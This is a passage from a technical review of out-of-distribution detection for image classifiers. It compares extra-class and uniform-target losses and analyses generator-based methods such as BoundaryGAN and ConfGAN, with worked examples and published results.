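Later work looked for remedies that keep the ReLU. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) attributes the overconfidence to the usual practice of training a single set of weights and ignoring uncertainty about them. Averaging predictions over many plausible sets of weights reduces the overconfidence, but *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) points out that such networks can still be overconfident far from the training data. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) combines a classifier with a second network that distinguishes data from outliers. It proves that the combination becomes less confident as inputs move away from the training data.

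### Images have bounded pixel values

The theorem concerns inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values are bounded. If they run from 0 to 1, no two colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, each with 3,072 values, are more than about 55 apart. Scaling an image up soon pushes some of its pixels out of the permitted range, possibly long before confidence gets high. Both Hein and colleagues and Vernekar and colleagues acknowledge that the result therefore doesn't apply directly to images.

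Confidence may still be high inside the box if one logit is far enough above the rest. Hein and colleagues tested this by multiplying images of random noise by the smallest factor that produced a confidence of 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN. After they moved the images back into the permitted range, over 98% still had a confidence above 95% on every dataset. But these images are unusual. At a factor of 28, about 96% of the values in uniform noise exceed the maximum, so the corrected image is almost entirely white. The test shows that confidently classified outliers exist inside the box, but not that they are common among the outliers a system would meet.

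Hein and colleagues ran a more informative test of how training for low confidence on one kind of image affects confidence on others. They trained classifiers to have low confidence on smoothed noise, using a loss that penalises the largest log-probability. On CIFAR-10, this gave the following average confidences.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Trained on noise outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Noise of the same kind | 82.5% | 10.0% |
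| SVHN | 80.0% | 32.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% |
| LSUN classrooms | 73.8% | 73.5% |

Low confidence spread to house numbers but hardly at all to photographs of objects and rooms. It wasn't reliable near the noise images either. When Hein and colleagues searched for the most confident image they could make by changing each pixel of a noise image by at most 0.3, the average confidence was 98.5%, so they began training on the images these searches found. These training outliers were far from the data, whereas Lee and colleagues want low confidence to spread from nearby ones. Still, the results give reason to doubt that low confidence spreads evenly in any direction.

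### Adding an extra class

Vernekar and colleagues propose giving the classifier an extra class for outliers. The loss, which Lee and colleagues had also tried, is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{\text{in}}}\left[-\log P_\theta(y\mid x)\right]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_{\text{out}}}\left[-\log P_\theta(K+1\mid x)\right]$$

Both terms are ordinary cross-entropies, and the outliers have the label $K+1$. The detector can reject an input when the extra class has a high probability.

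The theorem of Hein and colleagues still holds when the classifier has an extra class for outliers, but it need no longer be a problem. In each region that stretches to infinity, the probability of the class whose logit grows fastest approaches 1. This is wrong for every class when the target is uniform. But if the outlier class's logit grows fastest in every such region, the classifier correctly becomes more and more certain that distant inputs are outliers.

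The one-dimensional example has classes with logits of $2x$ and $x$. If an extra class with a logit of $3x-6$ is added, the first class still has a probability of 0.73 at $x=1$. The extra class overtakes it at $x=6$ and has a probability of 0.98 at $x=10$.

The losses also affect the logits' slopes differently. The uniform-target loss reaches its minimum when the logits are equal, where its gradient is zero. The extra-class loss keeps falling as the extra logit grows relative to the others. Training with it therefore tends to make this logit rise steeply from the data to the outliers, and the rise may well continue beyond them.

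The extra class's lead may also not last. If the extra logit's slope dropped to 1.5 in the last region, the first class's logit would eventually overtake it, however large the lead was at the training outliers. Vernekar and colleagues say that they cannot guarantee the outcome, and that it depends on how well the outliers follow the edge of the data. A gap in the ring of outliers could leave a known class with the steepest slope in the direction of the gap.

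In the experiment with training outliers near the data, the extra outlier class worked better than uniform predictions, because the network assigned test outliers to that class across the whole square. With training outliers from the whole square, both losses worked and neither was clearly better.

### Conflicting evidence on images

Lee and colleagues had compared the two losses on images and preferred the uniform target. In their text, SVHN is the data and CIFAR-10 supplies the training outliers, but their table lists SVHN as the training outliers. The table must be right, because its confidence-loss results, including a classification accuracy of 80.56%, are identical to those in their CIFAR-10 experiment.

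| Test outliers | Rejected, extra class | Rejected, uniform target | AUROC, extra class | AUROC, uniform target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (also the training outliers) | 99.6% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| TinyImageNet | 0.0% | 9.9% | 5.2% | 31.8% |
| LSUN | 0.0% | 10.5% | 5.6% | 34.8% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.0% | 3.3% | 0.1% | 14.1% |

Lee and colleagues attribute the near-zero AUROCs from training with an extra class to overfitting to the training outliers. But training with the uniform target also did worse than ordinary training on the two unseen sets of photographs, so the experiment is better evidence against using SVHN as a source of outliers than for either loss.

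Hendrycks and colleagues, who used large and varied sets of real outliers, also found the extra class "not as competitive". They mention this only briefly in their discussion, and their main experiments all use other losses.

Vernekar and colleagues suggest that the extra class did badly for Lee and colleagues because the generated outliers followed the edge of the data poorly. This can't be right as stated, since the outliers in that comparison were real house numbers. It is still reasonable to object that house numbers do not surround the photographs in CIFAR-10, so training on them does not push the classifier to favor the extra class in other directions.

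The most careful comparison comes from Bitterwolf and colleagues, who used the same network and training schedule for both losses. They also worked out what an ideal classifier with an extra class would learn. With $w(x)$ as before, the probability that an input is in-distribution, the ideal outputs are

$$P(K+1\mid x)=1-w(x),\qquad q_k=w(x)\,P(k\mid x)\ \text{ for } k\le K$$

The uniform target makes the classifier spread the probability $1-w(x)$ evenly over the known classes, while a classifier with an extra class assigns all of it to that class. Training with either loss therefore estimates the same quantity, so the resulting detectors should be similar wherever there are enough training outliers to estimate it.

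With the extra class, the detector can score an input by $1-P(K+1\mid x)$, which is $w(x)$, or by the largest probability among the known classes, which is high only if the input looks in-distribution and clearly belongs to one class. The table gives the mean FPR95 over the test sets that supplied no training outliers. 80 Million Tiny Images is a web collection that its creators have withdrawn, and Restricted ImageNet consists of nine broad animal classes.

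| Data | Training outliers | Uniform target | Extra class, $1-P(K+1\mid x)$ | Extra class, largest known-class probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | OpenImages | 15.2% | 18.8% | 16.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | OpenImages | 35.0% | 31.1% | 33.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 8.3% | 7.5% | 7.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 34.9% | 34.8% | 35.9% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Other ImageNet classes | 4.3% | 4.2% | 4.8% |
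| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 63.7% | 54.3% | 63.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 73.9% | 77.2% | 74.5% |

With varied photographs as training outliers (the first five rows), none of the three is consistently best, and the averages are 19.5%, 19.3% and 19.6%. This agrees with Vernekar and colleagues' result for widely spread outliers in the plane. It also suggests that Hendrycks and colleagues preferred the uniform target more because of details of training or scoring than because it has a general advantage.

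With SVHN as the training outliers, both losses do badly, but the extra class's AUROC doesn't fall to near zero as it did for Lee and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, its mean AUROC is 83.6% when the score is $1-P(K+1\mid x)$ and 89.6% when the score is the largest known-class probability, compared with 88.4% for the uniform target. Lee and colleagues used the first score, which probably worsened their results for the extra class but can't explain AUROCs near zero. Their less accurate network may also have extrapolated differently.

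The first score is erratic because it depends entirely on how the network separates data from the training outliers. House numbers are so easy to separate from CIFAR-10 photographs that the network can rely on almost any feature that differs between them, and that feature may not help with other images. The extra class trained on house numbers accepted only 0.5% of smoothed noise images but 100% of unsmoothed ones. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend scoring by the largest known-class probability when the outliers encountered in use may differ from those in training.

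Most of the disagreement thus seems to depend on where the training outliers lie. If they are spread over the kinds of input the detector will meet, the network extrapolates little and the two losses work about equally well. If they all come from one region far from the data, as house numbers do for CIFAR-10, neither loss is reliable. For Lee and colleagues' generator, the relevant case is outliers packed closely around the data. In that case the extra class has the stronger theoretical support, and it did better in the direct test on two-dimensional data. However, it needs outliers on all sides of the data, and Vernekar and colleagues found that the GAN left parts of the data's edge uncovered.

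None of these papers trained both losses on the same nearby outliers for an image dataset. The closest result is in a follow-up by Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation*, which trained an extra class on outliers made with an autoencoder. Trained on pictures of clothing, its classifier accepted 0.6% of random inputs that fell partly outside the pixel range, compared with 99.3% for the method of Lee and colleagues. But the two methods used different outliers as well as different losses, so the extra class may not explain the whole difference.

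## Training a generator to sample the edge of the data

An ordinary GAN is a poor source of outliers because its generator learns to reproduce the data. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Good Semi-supervised Learning That Requires a Bad GAN*, argued that a generator can help a classifier if it is deliberately trained not to do this. They worked on semi-supervised learning, where only a few training images have labels. Lee and colleagues built a similar generator for outlier detection and used the classifier to guide the generator's training.

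### Why an imperfect generator can help

The classifier of Dai and colleagues has an extra class for generated images. It learns to assign labelled images to their correct class, unlabelled images to any of the K real classes, and generated images to the extra class.

If the generator reproduces the data perfectly, real and generated images are indistinguishable, and the classifier does best by giving the extra class a probability of 1/2 everywhere. This doesn't constrain how it divides the other half among the real classes, so the generated images don't help it tell those classes apart.

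Dai and colleagues propose a "complement generator", which they define using the classifier's features, the inputs to its last layer. Each class forms a dense region in this feature space, and the generator covers the rest of a bounded area, including the gaps between classes.

They prove that such a generator leads the classifier to place the borders between classes correctly. They fix the extra class's logit at zero and assume the classifier handles its training images correctly. Every real image then has a positive logit for at least one real class, and no generated image does. If the classifier mistook a cat for a dog, the dog logit would be positive on that cat, as it is on any labelled dog. Each logit is a weighted sum of the features, so it changes linearly along the straight line between the two images' features, and the dog logit would have to be positive all the way. But that line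 crosses the gap between the classes, where the generated images keep the dog logit at or below zero, so the mistake is impossible.

The proof assumes a gap between the classes, generated images throughout that gap, and at least one labelled image in each dense region. It doesn't apply where classes overlap.

Dai and colleagues trained their generator with three loss terms. One keeps the average features of generated images close to those of real ones, and another spreads the samples out. The third penalises generated images that are too probable according to PixelCNN++, a separate network that estimates the density of images.

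The third term, a density penalty that steers the generator away from the data, contributed little. On SVHN with 1,000 labels, the spreading term cut classification error from 6.83% to 4.63%. A change to the classifier's loss then reduced it to 4.25%, and the density penalty reduced it to 4.19%. Dai and colleagues explain that few generated house numbers were realistic enough to incur the penalty. On MNIST, where the generated digits were realistic, the penalty reduced the number of misclassified test digits from 85.0 to 79.5, but this difference was smaller than the spread across runs (11.7 without the penalty and 9.8 with it).

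Lee and colleagues use the classifier's uncertainty instead of a density model, which they say may be unavailable or take a lot of compute to train. A density model may not have helped much anyway. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10 and used its density estimates to detect house numbers, the AUROC was only 15.8%, because the model usually assigned house numbers a higher density than the animals and vehicles it had trained on.

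### The joint objective and its three updates

Lee and colleagues train a classifier with weights $\theta$, a generator $G$ and a discriminator $D$ on one objective:

$$\min_G\max_D\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{\text{in}}}\left[-\log P_\theta(y\mid x)\right]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_G}\left[KL\left(U\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\right)\right]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_{\text{in}}}\left[\log D(x)\right]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_G}\left[\log(1-D(x))\right]$$

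The first two terms are the confidence loss, with the generator's distribution $P_G$ as the source of outliers. The last two are the standard GAN objective. The second term trains both the classifier and the generator. Sricharan and Srivastava later named the method BoundaryGAN.

Each round of training has three steps:

1. The discriminator receives a batch of real images without labels and a batch of generated images. It takes one gradient step towards telling them apart, exactly as in an ordinary GAN.
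2. The generator turns a new batch of random vectors into images, which pass through both the discriminator and the classifier. It takes one step to reduce $\log(1-D(G(z)))+\beta\,KL(U\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot\mid G(z)))$. It receives gradients from the other two networks but never a real image or a label.
3. The classifier receives a batch of labelled images and another batch of generated ones, and takes one step to reduce the confidence loss. It doesn't use the discriminator.

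After training, only the classifier is needed, and the detector thresholds its confidence as before.

In the second step, the generator receives two gradients for each image. Suppose the classifier labels a generated image as a 7 with a confidence of 0.91. The gradient of the KL term is backpropagated through the classifier to the pixels and indicates how to make the image look less like a 7. The discriminator's gradient indicates how to make it look more like the training digits. Lee and colleagues expect the two to balance at the edge of the data, where images still resemble the data but the classifier is unsure of their class.

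However, the KL term can be reduced either by the generator moving its samples to places where the classifier is uncertain, or by the classifier becoming uncertain where the samples already are. If the samples lie on the data, the second change makes the classifier less confident about real images without moving the samples.

### A two-cell example

A small example, with the input space divided into two cells, shows how strongly the KL term pushes the generator away from the data. The first cell contains all the data, and a ten-class classifier has a confidence of 0.91 there, giving a KL divergence of 1.85. The second cell is empty, and the classifier's predictions there are already uniform, so the divergence is zero. The generator puts a share $g$ of its samples in the first cell and the rest in the second.

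The ideal discriminator's output, the data's share of the total density at each point, is $1/(1+g)$ in the data cell and 0 in the empty cell. Substituting these values into the objective gives the generator's loss, up to a constant:

$$L(g)=g\log g-(1+g)\log(1+g)+1.85\,\beta g$$

Its derivative is $\log\frac{g}{1+g}+1.85\beta$, which is zero when

$$g=\frac{1}{e^{1.85\beta}-1}$$

If this exceeds 1, the best the generator can do is to put all its samples on the data.

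| Beta | Share of generated samples on the data |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% |
| 0.37 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 66% |
| 1 | 19% |
| 2 | 2.5% |

With a small beta, the KL term has no effect on where the samples go, and the generator trains as it would in an ordinary GAN. A larger beta moves most samples out of the data cell, but some remain there at any finite beta. When generated samples are very rare in that cell, the ideal discriminator assigns any sample there a probability close to 1 of being real, so placing a few there always lowers the generator's loss.

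So far the classifier has stayed fixed. In joint training it also adapts to the generator, and the earlier formula for an ideal classifier shows how. With a beta of 1 and 19% of the generated samples on the data, the classifier's confidence on the data falls from 0.91 to 0.86 and the KL divergence there falls from 1.85 to 1.45. This weakens the KL term, so the optimal share of generated samples on the data rises to 31%. Repeating the two steps raises that share to 50%, then 82%, then 100%. By then the generator is an ordinary GAN, and the classifier's confidence on the data has dropped to 0.55.

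With a beta of 2, the same steps have the opposite effect, and the share of the generator's samples on the data falls from 2.5% to 0.7% and then towards zero. Real networks take small steps and never reach these ideal responses, so the exact values matter little. But a modest change in beta could plausibly determine whether the generator leaves the data.

In experiments with a beta of 1, generators also produced samples that looked like data. When Lee and colleagues trained their generator on handwritten digits, its images looked less like digits than an ordinary GAN's, but some were still "new digit-like images". On a dataset of handwritten characters, Sricharan and Srivastava found that BoundaryGAN produced what looked like complete characters.

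### Uncertain predictions as a sign of low density

The KL term can steer the generator towards low density only if uncertain predictions indicate low density. Lee and colleagues assume this when they approximate the density of the data by $\exp(KL(U\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot\mid x)))$. Under this approximation, density is lowest where predictions are uniform and high where they are confident.

This is a crude estimate of density. Raising a ten-class classifier's confidence from 0.91 to 0.9991 multiplies the estimate by more than sixty, although a clear image is not necessarily more common than a slightly less clear one. Ordinary classifiers are also confident on many inputs that look nothing like the data, and the approximation assigns all of these a high density.

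Real inputs can be uncertain too. If two classes overlap, the inputs between them belong to the data and may be common, but a good classifier gives them nearly equal probabilities. The calculation from the two-cell example extends to this case. For a fixed classifier and an ideal discriminator, the generator's best density at a point $x$ on the data is

$$p_G(x)=\frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{e^{\beta\,KL(x)}-1}$$

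where $KL(x)$ is the divergence at that point. This holds as long as the total share on the data stays below 1 and the classifier gives uniform predictions somewhere off the data. The smaller the divergence, the more generated samples land on real inputs.

In an example with two classes and a beta of 1, the classifier's probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01 for 95% of the data (the clear inputs) and 0.7 and 0.3 for the other 5% (the ambiguous inputs). The generator's density is about a quarter of the data's on the clear inputs and eleven times the data's on the ambiguous ones. So 24% of the generated samples are clear inputs, 55% are ambiguous inputs, and only 21% are outliers.

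More classes reduce the problem. Suppose a ten-class classifier gives an image a probability of 0.46 for each of two classes and 0.01 for each of the other eight. The divergence is still 1.54, because it depends mostly on the eight classes with low probabilities. The generator's density is 0.27 times the data's at this image, and 0.19 times at an image with a confidence of 0.91. With ten classes, the generator therefore concentrates on real images only if they could belong to almost any class, such as badly blurred ones. Lee and colleagues illustrated their method on points from two classes, where overlap would do the most harm, but all their image experiments have ten classes.

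### What keeps the samples near the data

The KL term pushes samples away from the data. Lee and colleagues rely on the GAN terms to keep the samples from going too far, because the GAN loss is high for samples far from the edge. But for an ideal discriminator, the loss is just as high for samples barely outside the data.

*The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) describes the ideal discriminator's output as depending only on the balance of real and generated densities at each point. In the two-cell example, the output is zero throughout the empty cell, whether a sample lies next to the data or a thousand units away. The classifier's predictions are also uniform throughout that cell, so the loss does not favour samples in the cell that are closer to the data.

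Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) prove in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* that if the data and the generated samples occupy separate closed and bounded regions, a perfect discriminator exists that outputs 1 around the data and 0 around the samples. Its gradient is zero in both places, so the generator cannot learn from it. The divergence that an ordinary GAN minimises stays at its maximum of $\log 2$, however close the two regions are.

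They also show that a perfect discriminator usually exists even when the real and generated images overlap. Images fill only a thin, low-dimensional part of the space of all possible pixel values, and so do a generator's outputs when its random vector has fewer dimensions than the image. Two such sets typically meet only where almost none of the samples lie.

Arjovsky and Bottou tested this on a DCGAN, the kind of convolutional GAN that Lee and colleagues used. They trained it for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, then froze the generator and trained a new discriminator. The new discriminator's accuracy reached 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 steps, even when the generated images were very good.

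In practice, the generated images' closeness to the data has to come from the networks' imperfections. A discriminator that takes one gradient step per round is far from ideal, and its output probably falls gradually as images look less like the data, which gives the generator a slope to follow toward the data. The generator is also a continuous function, so if its random input vectors come from one connected region, its images form a connected region too. To produce images from two separate classes, it must also produce some in between.

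A gradual slope works only if the classifier's confidence falls faster than the discriminator's output. Suppose that at a distance $d$ from the data, the discriminator outputs $0.5e^{-d}$ and the KL divergence is $1.85e^{-2d}$. With a beta of 1, the generator's loss for a single sample is lowest at a distance of about 1.9, as Lee and colleagues intend, but this minimum is only 0.04 below the loss for a sample infinitely far away. If the divergence falls as $1.85e^{-d}$ instead, the loss keeps decreasing with distance, and the sample drifts away from the data.

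A more reliable way to encode distance is to add random noise to both real and generated images before the discriminator receives them. *A Brief Introduction to Generative Models* (2021) explains that enough noise makes the two distributions overlap, so the ratio of their densities is well defined even if the original images never coincide. The divergence between the noisy distributions also sets an upper limit on the Wasserstein distance between the original ones. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance one would have to move the samples of one distribution to obtain the other, so it depends on how far apart they are. Dai and colleagues added such noise to their discriminator's inputs, but the algorithm that Lee and colleagues describe does not include this step.

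The discriminator can also become too good. *Stabilizing Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) explains that as a discriminator approaches perfect accuracy, the generator's gradients shrink towards zero. This slows or stops learning in an ordinary GAN, but in BoundaryGAN the classifier's gradient remains, so the generator would keep moving towards uncertain predictions without the discriminator's gradient to keep it near the data.

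A standard remedy for weak generator gradients, from *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014), is to train the generator to increase $\log D(G(z))$ instead of reducing $\log(1-D(G(z)))$. This gives much stronger gradients when the discriminator easily rejects the samples. Lee and colleagues' algorithm still reduces $\log(1-D(G(z)))$.

In a test on points in a plane drawn from two Gaussian clusters, an ordinary GAN's samples covered the dense centres, while the proposed generator's samples lay around the edge. This is direct evidence that the balance can work in two dimensions, though the classifier had already been trained on outliers from the surrounding area.

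### Whether the training must converge

Lee and colleagues write that their algorithm is "guaranteed to converge" because it steadily decreases the objective. But the first of the three steps trains the discriminator to increase the objective, so the decrease can't be steady. The other two steps may also increase it, because they use small random batches, and an update that lowers the objective on one batch may raise it on the whole dataset.

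A min-max objective can keep alternating updates going forever. Take the function $xy$, which one player minimises by changing $x$ and the other maximises by changing $y$. The solution is $x=y=0$. If they start at $x=1$ and $y=0$, take turns with a step size of 1, and $y$ moves first, the pair $(x,y)$ goes through

$$(1,0)\to(0,1)\to(-1,1)\to(-1,0)\to(0,-1)\to(1,-1)\to(1,0)$$

and repeats. Every move improves the mover's own position, but they never get to the solution. Smaller steps only make the loop longer.

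The solution here is a saddle point, which is a minimum in one direction and a maximum in the other. *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) notes that a proof that a GAN converges must first show that such a point exists.

Goodfellow and colleagues proved that ordinary GANs converge under strict conditions. Their proof assumes that the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step and that each update changes the generator's density directly, by a small enough amount. The objective is convex in that density, so the updates lead to the single best solution.

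Their argument would extend to BoundaryGAN with a fixed classifier, since the KL term is a weighted average over the generator's density and adding it keeps the objective convex. It doesn't cover joint training, where the weights change whenever the classifier does. In the two-cell example with a beta of 1, the best share on the data is 19% when the classifier is fixed, but rises to 100% once the classifier responds.

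Practical training of an ordinary GAN doesn't meet the conditions either. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that training adjusts a network's weights rather than a density, and that the weight space can have many critical points. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) notes that the discriminator is also only an approximation, because it is a network of limited size trained on a finite dataset.

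A failure to converge wouldn't necessarily harm the classifier. A generator that keeps moving around the edge of the data would show the classifier outliers from many places during training. But the classifier might also forget earlier outliers, and its performance could then depend on when training stopped.

### Results on images

Lee and colleagues trained the 13-layer classifier from their earlier experiments together with a DCGAN. The table shows the AUROC and the share of outliers rejected at the threshold that accepts 95% of the data.

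| Data | Test outliers | Rejected, usual loss | Rejected, BoundaryGAN | AUROC, usual loss | AUROC, BoundaryGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 47.4% | 90.1% | 62.6% | 97.6% |
| SVHN | TinyImageNet | 49.0% | 99.0% | 64.6% | 99.6% |
| SVHN | LSUN | 46.3% | 98.9% | 61.8% | 99.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 13.7% | 25.4% | 46.6% | 66.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 13.6% | 35.0% | 39.6% | 72.0% |
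| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 14.0% | 39.1% | 40.7% | 75.1% |

Detection improved in all six cases. The classifier trained on house numbers detected photographs of objects and scenes nearly perfectly. The relative gains were also large for the classifier trained on CIFAR-10, but it still accepted between 61% and 75% of the outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues' more accurate CIFAR-10 network accepted 53.0% on average after ordinary training, though on somewhat different test sets. So a more accurate classifier trained without generated outliers may do at least as well as this one trained with them.

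Lee and colleagues also say that BoundaryGAN beat training on real outliers, which is true for CIFAR-10 but not for SVHN. The real outliers for CIFAR-10 were house numbers, a poor choice that left the rejection rates for TinyImageNet and LSUN at about 10%. For SVHN they were CIFAR-10 images, a suitable choice that gave 100.0% on both, slightly more than BoundaryGAN's 99.0% and 98.9%.

To test whether steering the generator toward the edge of the data matters, they also trained the classifier on samples from an ordinary GAN. These samples often improved detection, but BoundaryGAN did better in every case.

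Even an ordinary GAN helps, which is surprising because samples that perfectly matched the training data would only lower the classifier's confidence on that data. Lee and colleagues suggest that a real GAN is imperfect and produces a few samples at the edge of the data by accident.

However, the comparison with the ordinary GAN doesn't isolate the effect of the KL term on the generator. The ordinary GAN had finished training before the classifier used its samples, whereas BoundaryGAN's generator trained alongside the classifier. That classifier therefore also received crude images from early in the generator's training, and samples that kept changing afterwards. A fairer test would train an ordinary GAN alongside the classifier.

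Classification accuracy hardly changed, going from 80.14% to 81.39% on CIFAR-10 and from 93.82% to 93.81% on SVHN. With samples from the ordinary GAN, it was 80.27% on CIFAR-10 and 94.08% on SVHN.

Lee and colleagues also measured calibration on in-distribution data, meaning how well the classifier's confidence matches its accuracy. To compute the expected calibration error, they sorted the test images into 20 bins by confidence and averaged the gap between each bin's mean confidence and its accuracy, weighting each bin by its number of images. They repeated the measurement after temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one constant chosen to improve calibration.

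| Data | Temperature scaling | Usual loss | BoundaryGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No | 18.45% | 14.62% |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 7.07% | 6.19% |
| SVHN | No | 5.30% | 5.13% |
| SVHN | Yes | 2.80% | 1.39% |

BoundaryGAN reduced calibration error in every row, but temperature scaling alone reduced it more than BoundaryGAN alone. The improvement also isn't evidence that the generator found the edge of the data, because anything that moderately lowers an overconfident classifier's confidence improves its calibration, including training on generated samples that lie on the data.

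### Tuning on the test outliers

Lee and colleagues present BoundaryGAN as a way to train without real outliers, and neither the classifier nor the generator learns directly from any. But the team did use real outliers to choose the settings, as in their tests of the confidence loss. They considered 126 combinations of 21 beta values from 0 to 2, two batch sizes and three learning rates, and chose the one with the lowest detection error on 1,000 images from each outlier dataset.

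This matters more for BoundaryGAN than for a method with a fixed source of outliers, because beta also affects where the generator puts its samples. In the two-cell example, raising beta from 0 to 2 moves the samples from entirely on the data to almost entirely off it. Choosing beta with images from the test dataset could therefore select a generator whose samples happen to suit that kind of outlier.

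The range also includes a beta of zero, which turns off the uniform-target loss and leaves ordinary training. If every larger value made detection worse on the tuning images, the procedure would choose the ordinary classifier. BoundaryGAN never doing worse than ordinary training is therefore weak evidence for the method. The size of the gains is better evidence, since a choice among 126 settings is unlikely to turn 14.0% into 39.1% by luck alone.

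Hendrycks and colleagues object that nobody could tune a deployed system this way, because its outliers are unknown. They add that Lee and colleagues trained and tuned a new network for each outlier dataset, and they decline to compare the published results directly with their own. A deployed system uses a single classifier for all kinds of outliers, and a setting that suits house numbers may not suit photographs of rooms. When Hendrycks and colleagues ran the published code with its default settings and one network for all the test sets, the gains were much smaller.

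## Training a generator to find outliers the classifier is confident about

BoundaryGAN's generator moves its samples to places where the classifier is already uncertain. Sricharan and Srivastava's ConfGAN keeps the same three networks but reverses the generator's goal. Its generator learns to produce samples that lie outside the data distribution but that the classifier is confident about. The classifier then learns to assign equal probability to every class on those samples.

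### Cooperating and opposing generators

In BoundaryGAN, the generator and the classifier both reduce the same KL term. Each time the generator lowers this term, it replaces samples the classifier could learn from with samples that change the classifier very little. With ten classes, the term's gradient on the top logit is 0.81 at a confidence of 0.91 but only 0.09 at a confidence of 0.19. Lee and colleagues point out that the term is close to zero for every outlier once the classifier predicts uniformly off the data.

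In ConfGAN, the generator is trained to raise the KL term and the classifier to lower it. The generator therefore produces samples on which the classifier is wrongly confident, and once training corrects those predictions, it must produce different ones. Sricharan and Srivastava argue that these samples can cover a much larger region than the edge of the data.

BoundaryGAN's samples can still be useful despite this argument. If training on labelled images raises the classifier's confidence near one of these samples, the sample's gradient grows and pushes the confidence back down. Also, an outlier the classifier is confident about may look unlike any input the detector will be given, and correcting it might then do little for the outliers that do appear.

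### The objective and its two divergences

The published objective is

$$\min_\theta\max_G\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{\text{in}}}\left[-\log P_\theta(y\mid x)\right]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[KL\left(P_\theta(\cdot\mid G(z))\,\|\,U\right)\right]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_{\text{in}}}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

The generator maximises the whole expression, whereas BoundaryGAN's generator minimises it. In practice, only the generator uses the reverse divergence shown here. The classifier still minimises the forward divergence, $KL(U\,\|\,P)$, because it gives stronger gradients on confident predictions.

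Sricharan and Srivastava say little about why the generator needs the reverse divergence. One good reason is that the forward divergence can be large even when the classifier isn't confident. Suppose a ten-class classifier gives one class a probability of one in a billion and splits the rest evenly over the other nine. Its confidence is only 0.11, yet the forward divergence is 1.75, almost as high as the 1.85 for a confidence of 0.91. A generator that maximised the forward divergence could therefore succeed by finding images for which a single class has a near-zero probability. The reverse divergence separates the two cases, at 0.11 for the first and 1.80 for the second. The forward divergence also has no upper limit, so it could outweigh the GAN terms at any beta.

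Since the two networks use different divergences, they don't train on one shared objective, and a proof about the printed formula might not apply to the algorithm. The generator also searches only locally. Both divergences have zero gradient at a uniform prediction, so once the classifier has flattened its predictions around the generated samples, the KL term gives the generator almost no gradient toward other errors.

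The paper's wording contradicts its aim in two places. It describes BoundaryGAN's samples as having "low entropy" under the classifier, but minimising the divergence from uniform gives high entropy. It also says ConfGAN's classifier learns to produce low-entropy outputs on generated samples, but the abstract and the loss both specify high entropy. Its formula for BoundaryGAN also uses the reverse divergence, whereas Lee and colleagues used the forward one.

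### What keeps the samples near the data

An ordinary generator lowers $\log(1-D(G(z)))$ by making samples that pass as real. ConfGAN's generator raises it, which favours samples that the discriminator easily rejects, so both networks push the term in the same direction. This fits the stated aim of generating samples that are not from the training distribution, but the term does not draw the samples towards that distribution.

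If the discriminator applies a sigmoid to a score $s$, the derivative of $\log(1-D)$ with respect to $s$ is $-D$. The term therefore pushes hard on samples the discriminator classifies as real and hardly at all on samples it rejects, whether they lie just outside the data or very far away. This keeps generated samples out of the data but doesn't keep them close to it. Since ReLU networks are confident far from the data in almost every direction, the generator could satisfy both of its terms there. With images, the limited pixel range at least bounds how far away the samples can move.

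The classifier's training may keep the generated outliers closer to the data. As the classifier learns to make uniform predictions in regions the generator has sampled, the regions where it remains confident should increasingly be those that are hard to separate from the data, because the classification loss keeps its confidence high on the data itself. *Unsupervised and Semi-supervised Learning with Categorical Generative Adversarial Networks* (Springenberg, 2015) trained a generator in a similar way, without a separate real-or-fake discriminator. The classifier learned to make confident predictions on real images and uncertain ones on generated images, while the generator learned to make images that got confident predictions. This was enough to produce realistic images. Springenberg's generator also had to spread its samples equally over the classes. ConfGAN has no such requirement, so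 its generator could succeed by producing only outliers that the classifier confidently assigns to a single class.

If the classifier's confidence pulls hard enough, samples can end up on the data. In the earlier two-cell example, the classifier has a confidence of 0.91 on the data and gives uniform predictions elsewhere. With an ideal discriminator and a share $g$ of the samples on the data, moving one more sample there changes the generator's objective by

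$$1.80\,\beta+\log\frac{g}{1+g}$$

This is positive when $g$ exceeds $1/(e^{1.80\beta}-1)$. Nearly the same formula gave the share at which BoundaryGAN's generator settles, but here it gives a tipping point. With a beta of 1, samples move off the data if fewer than 20% of them are on it, and otherwise the rest move onto it too. With a beta of 0.1, the tipping point is above 100%, so samples always move off the data.

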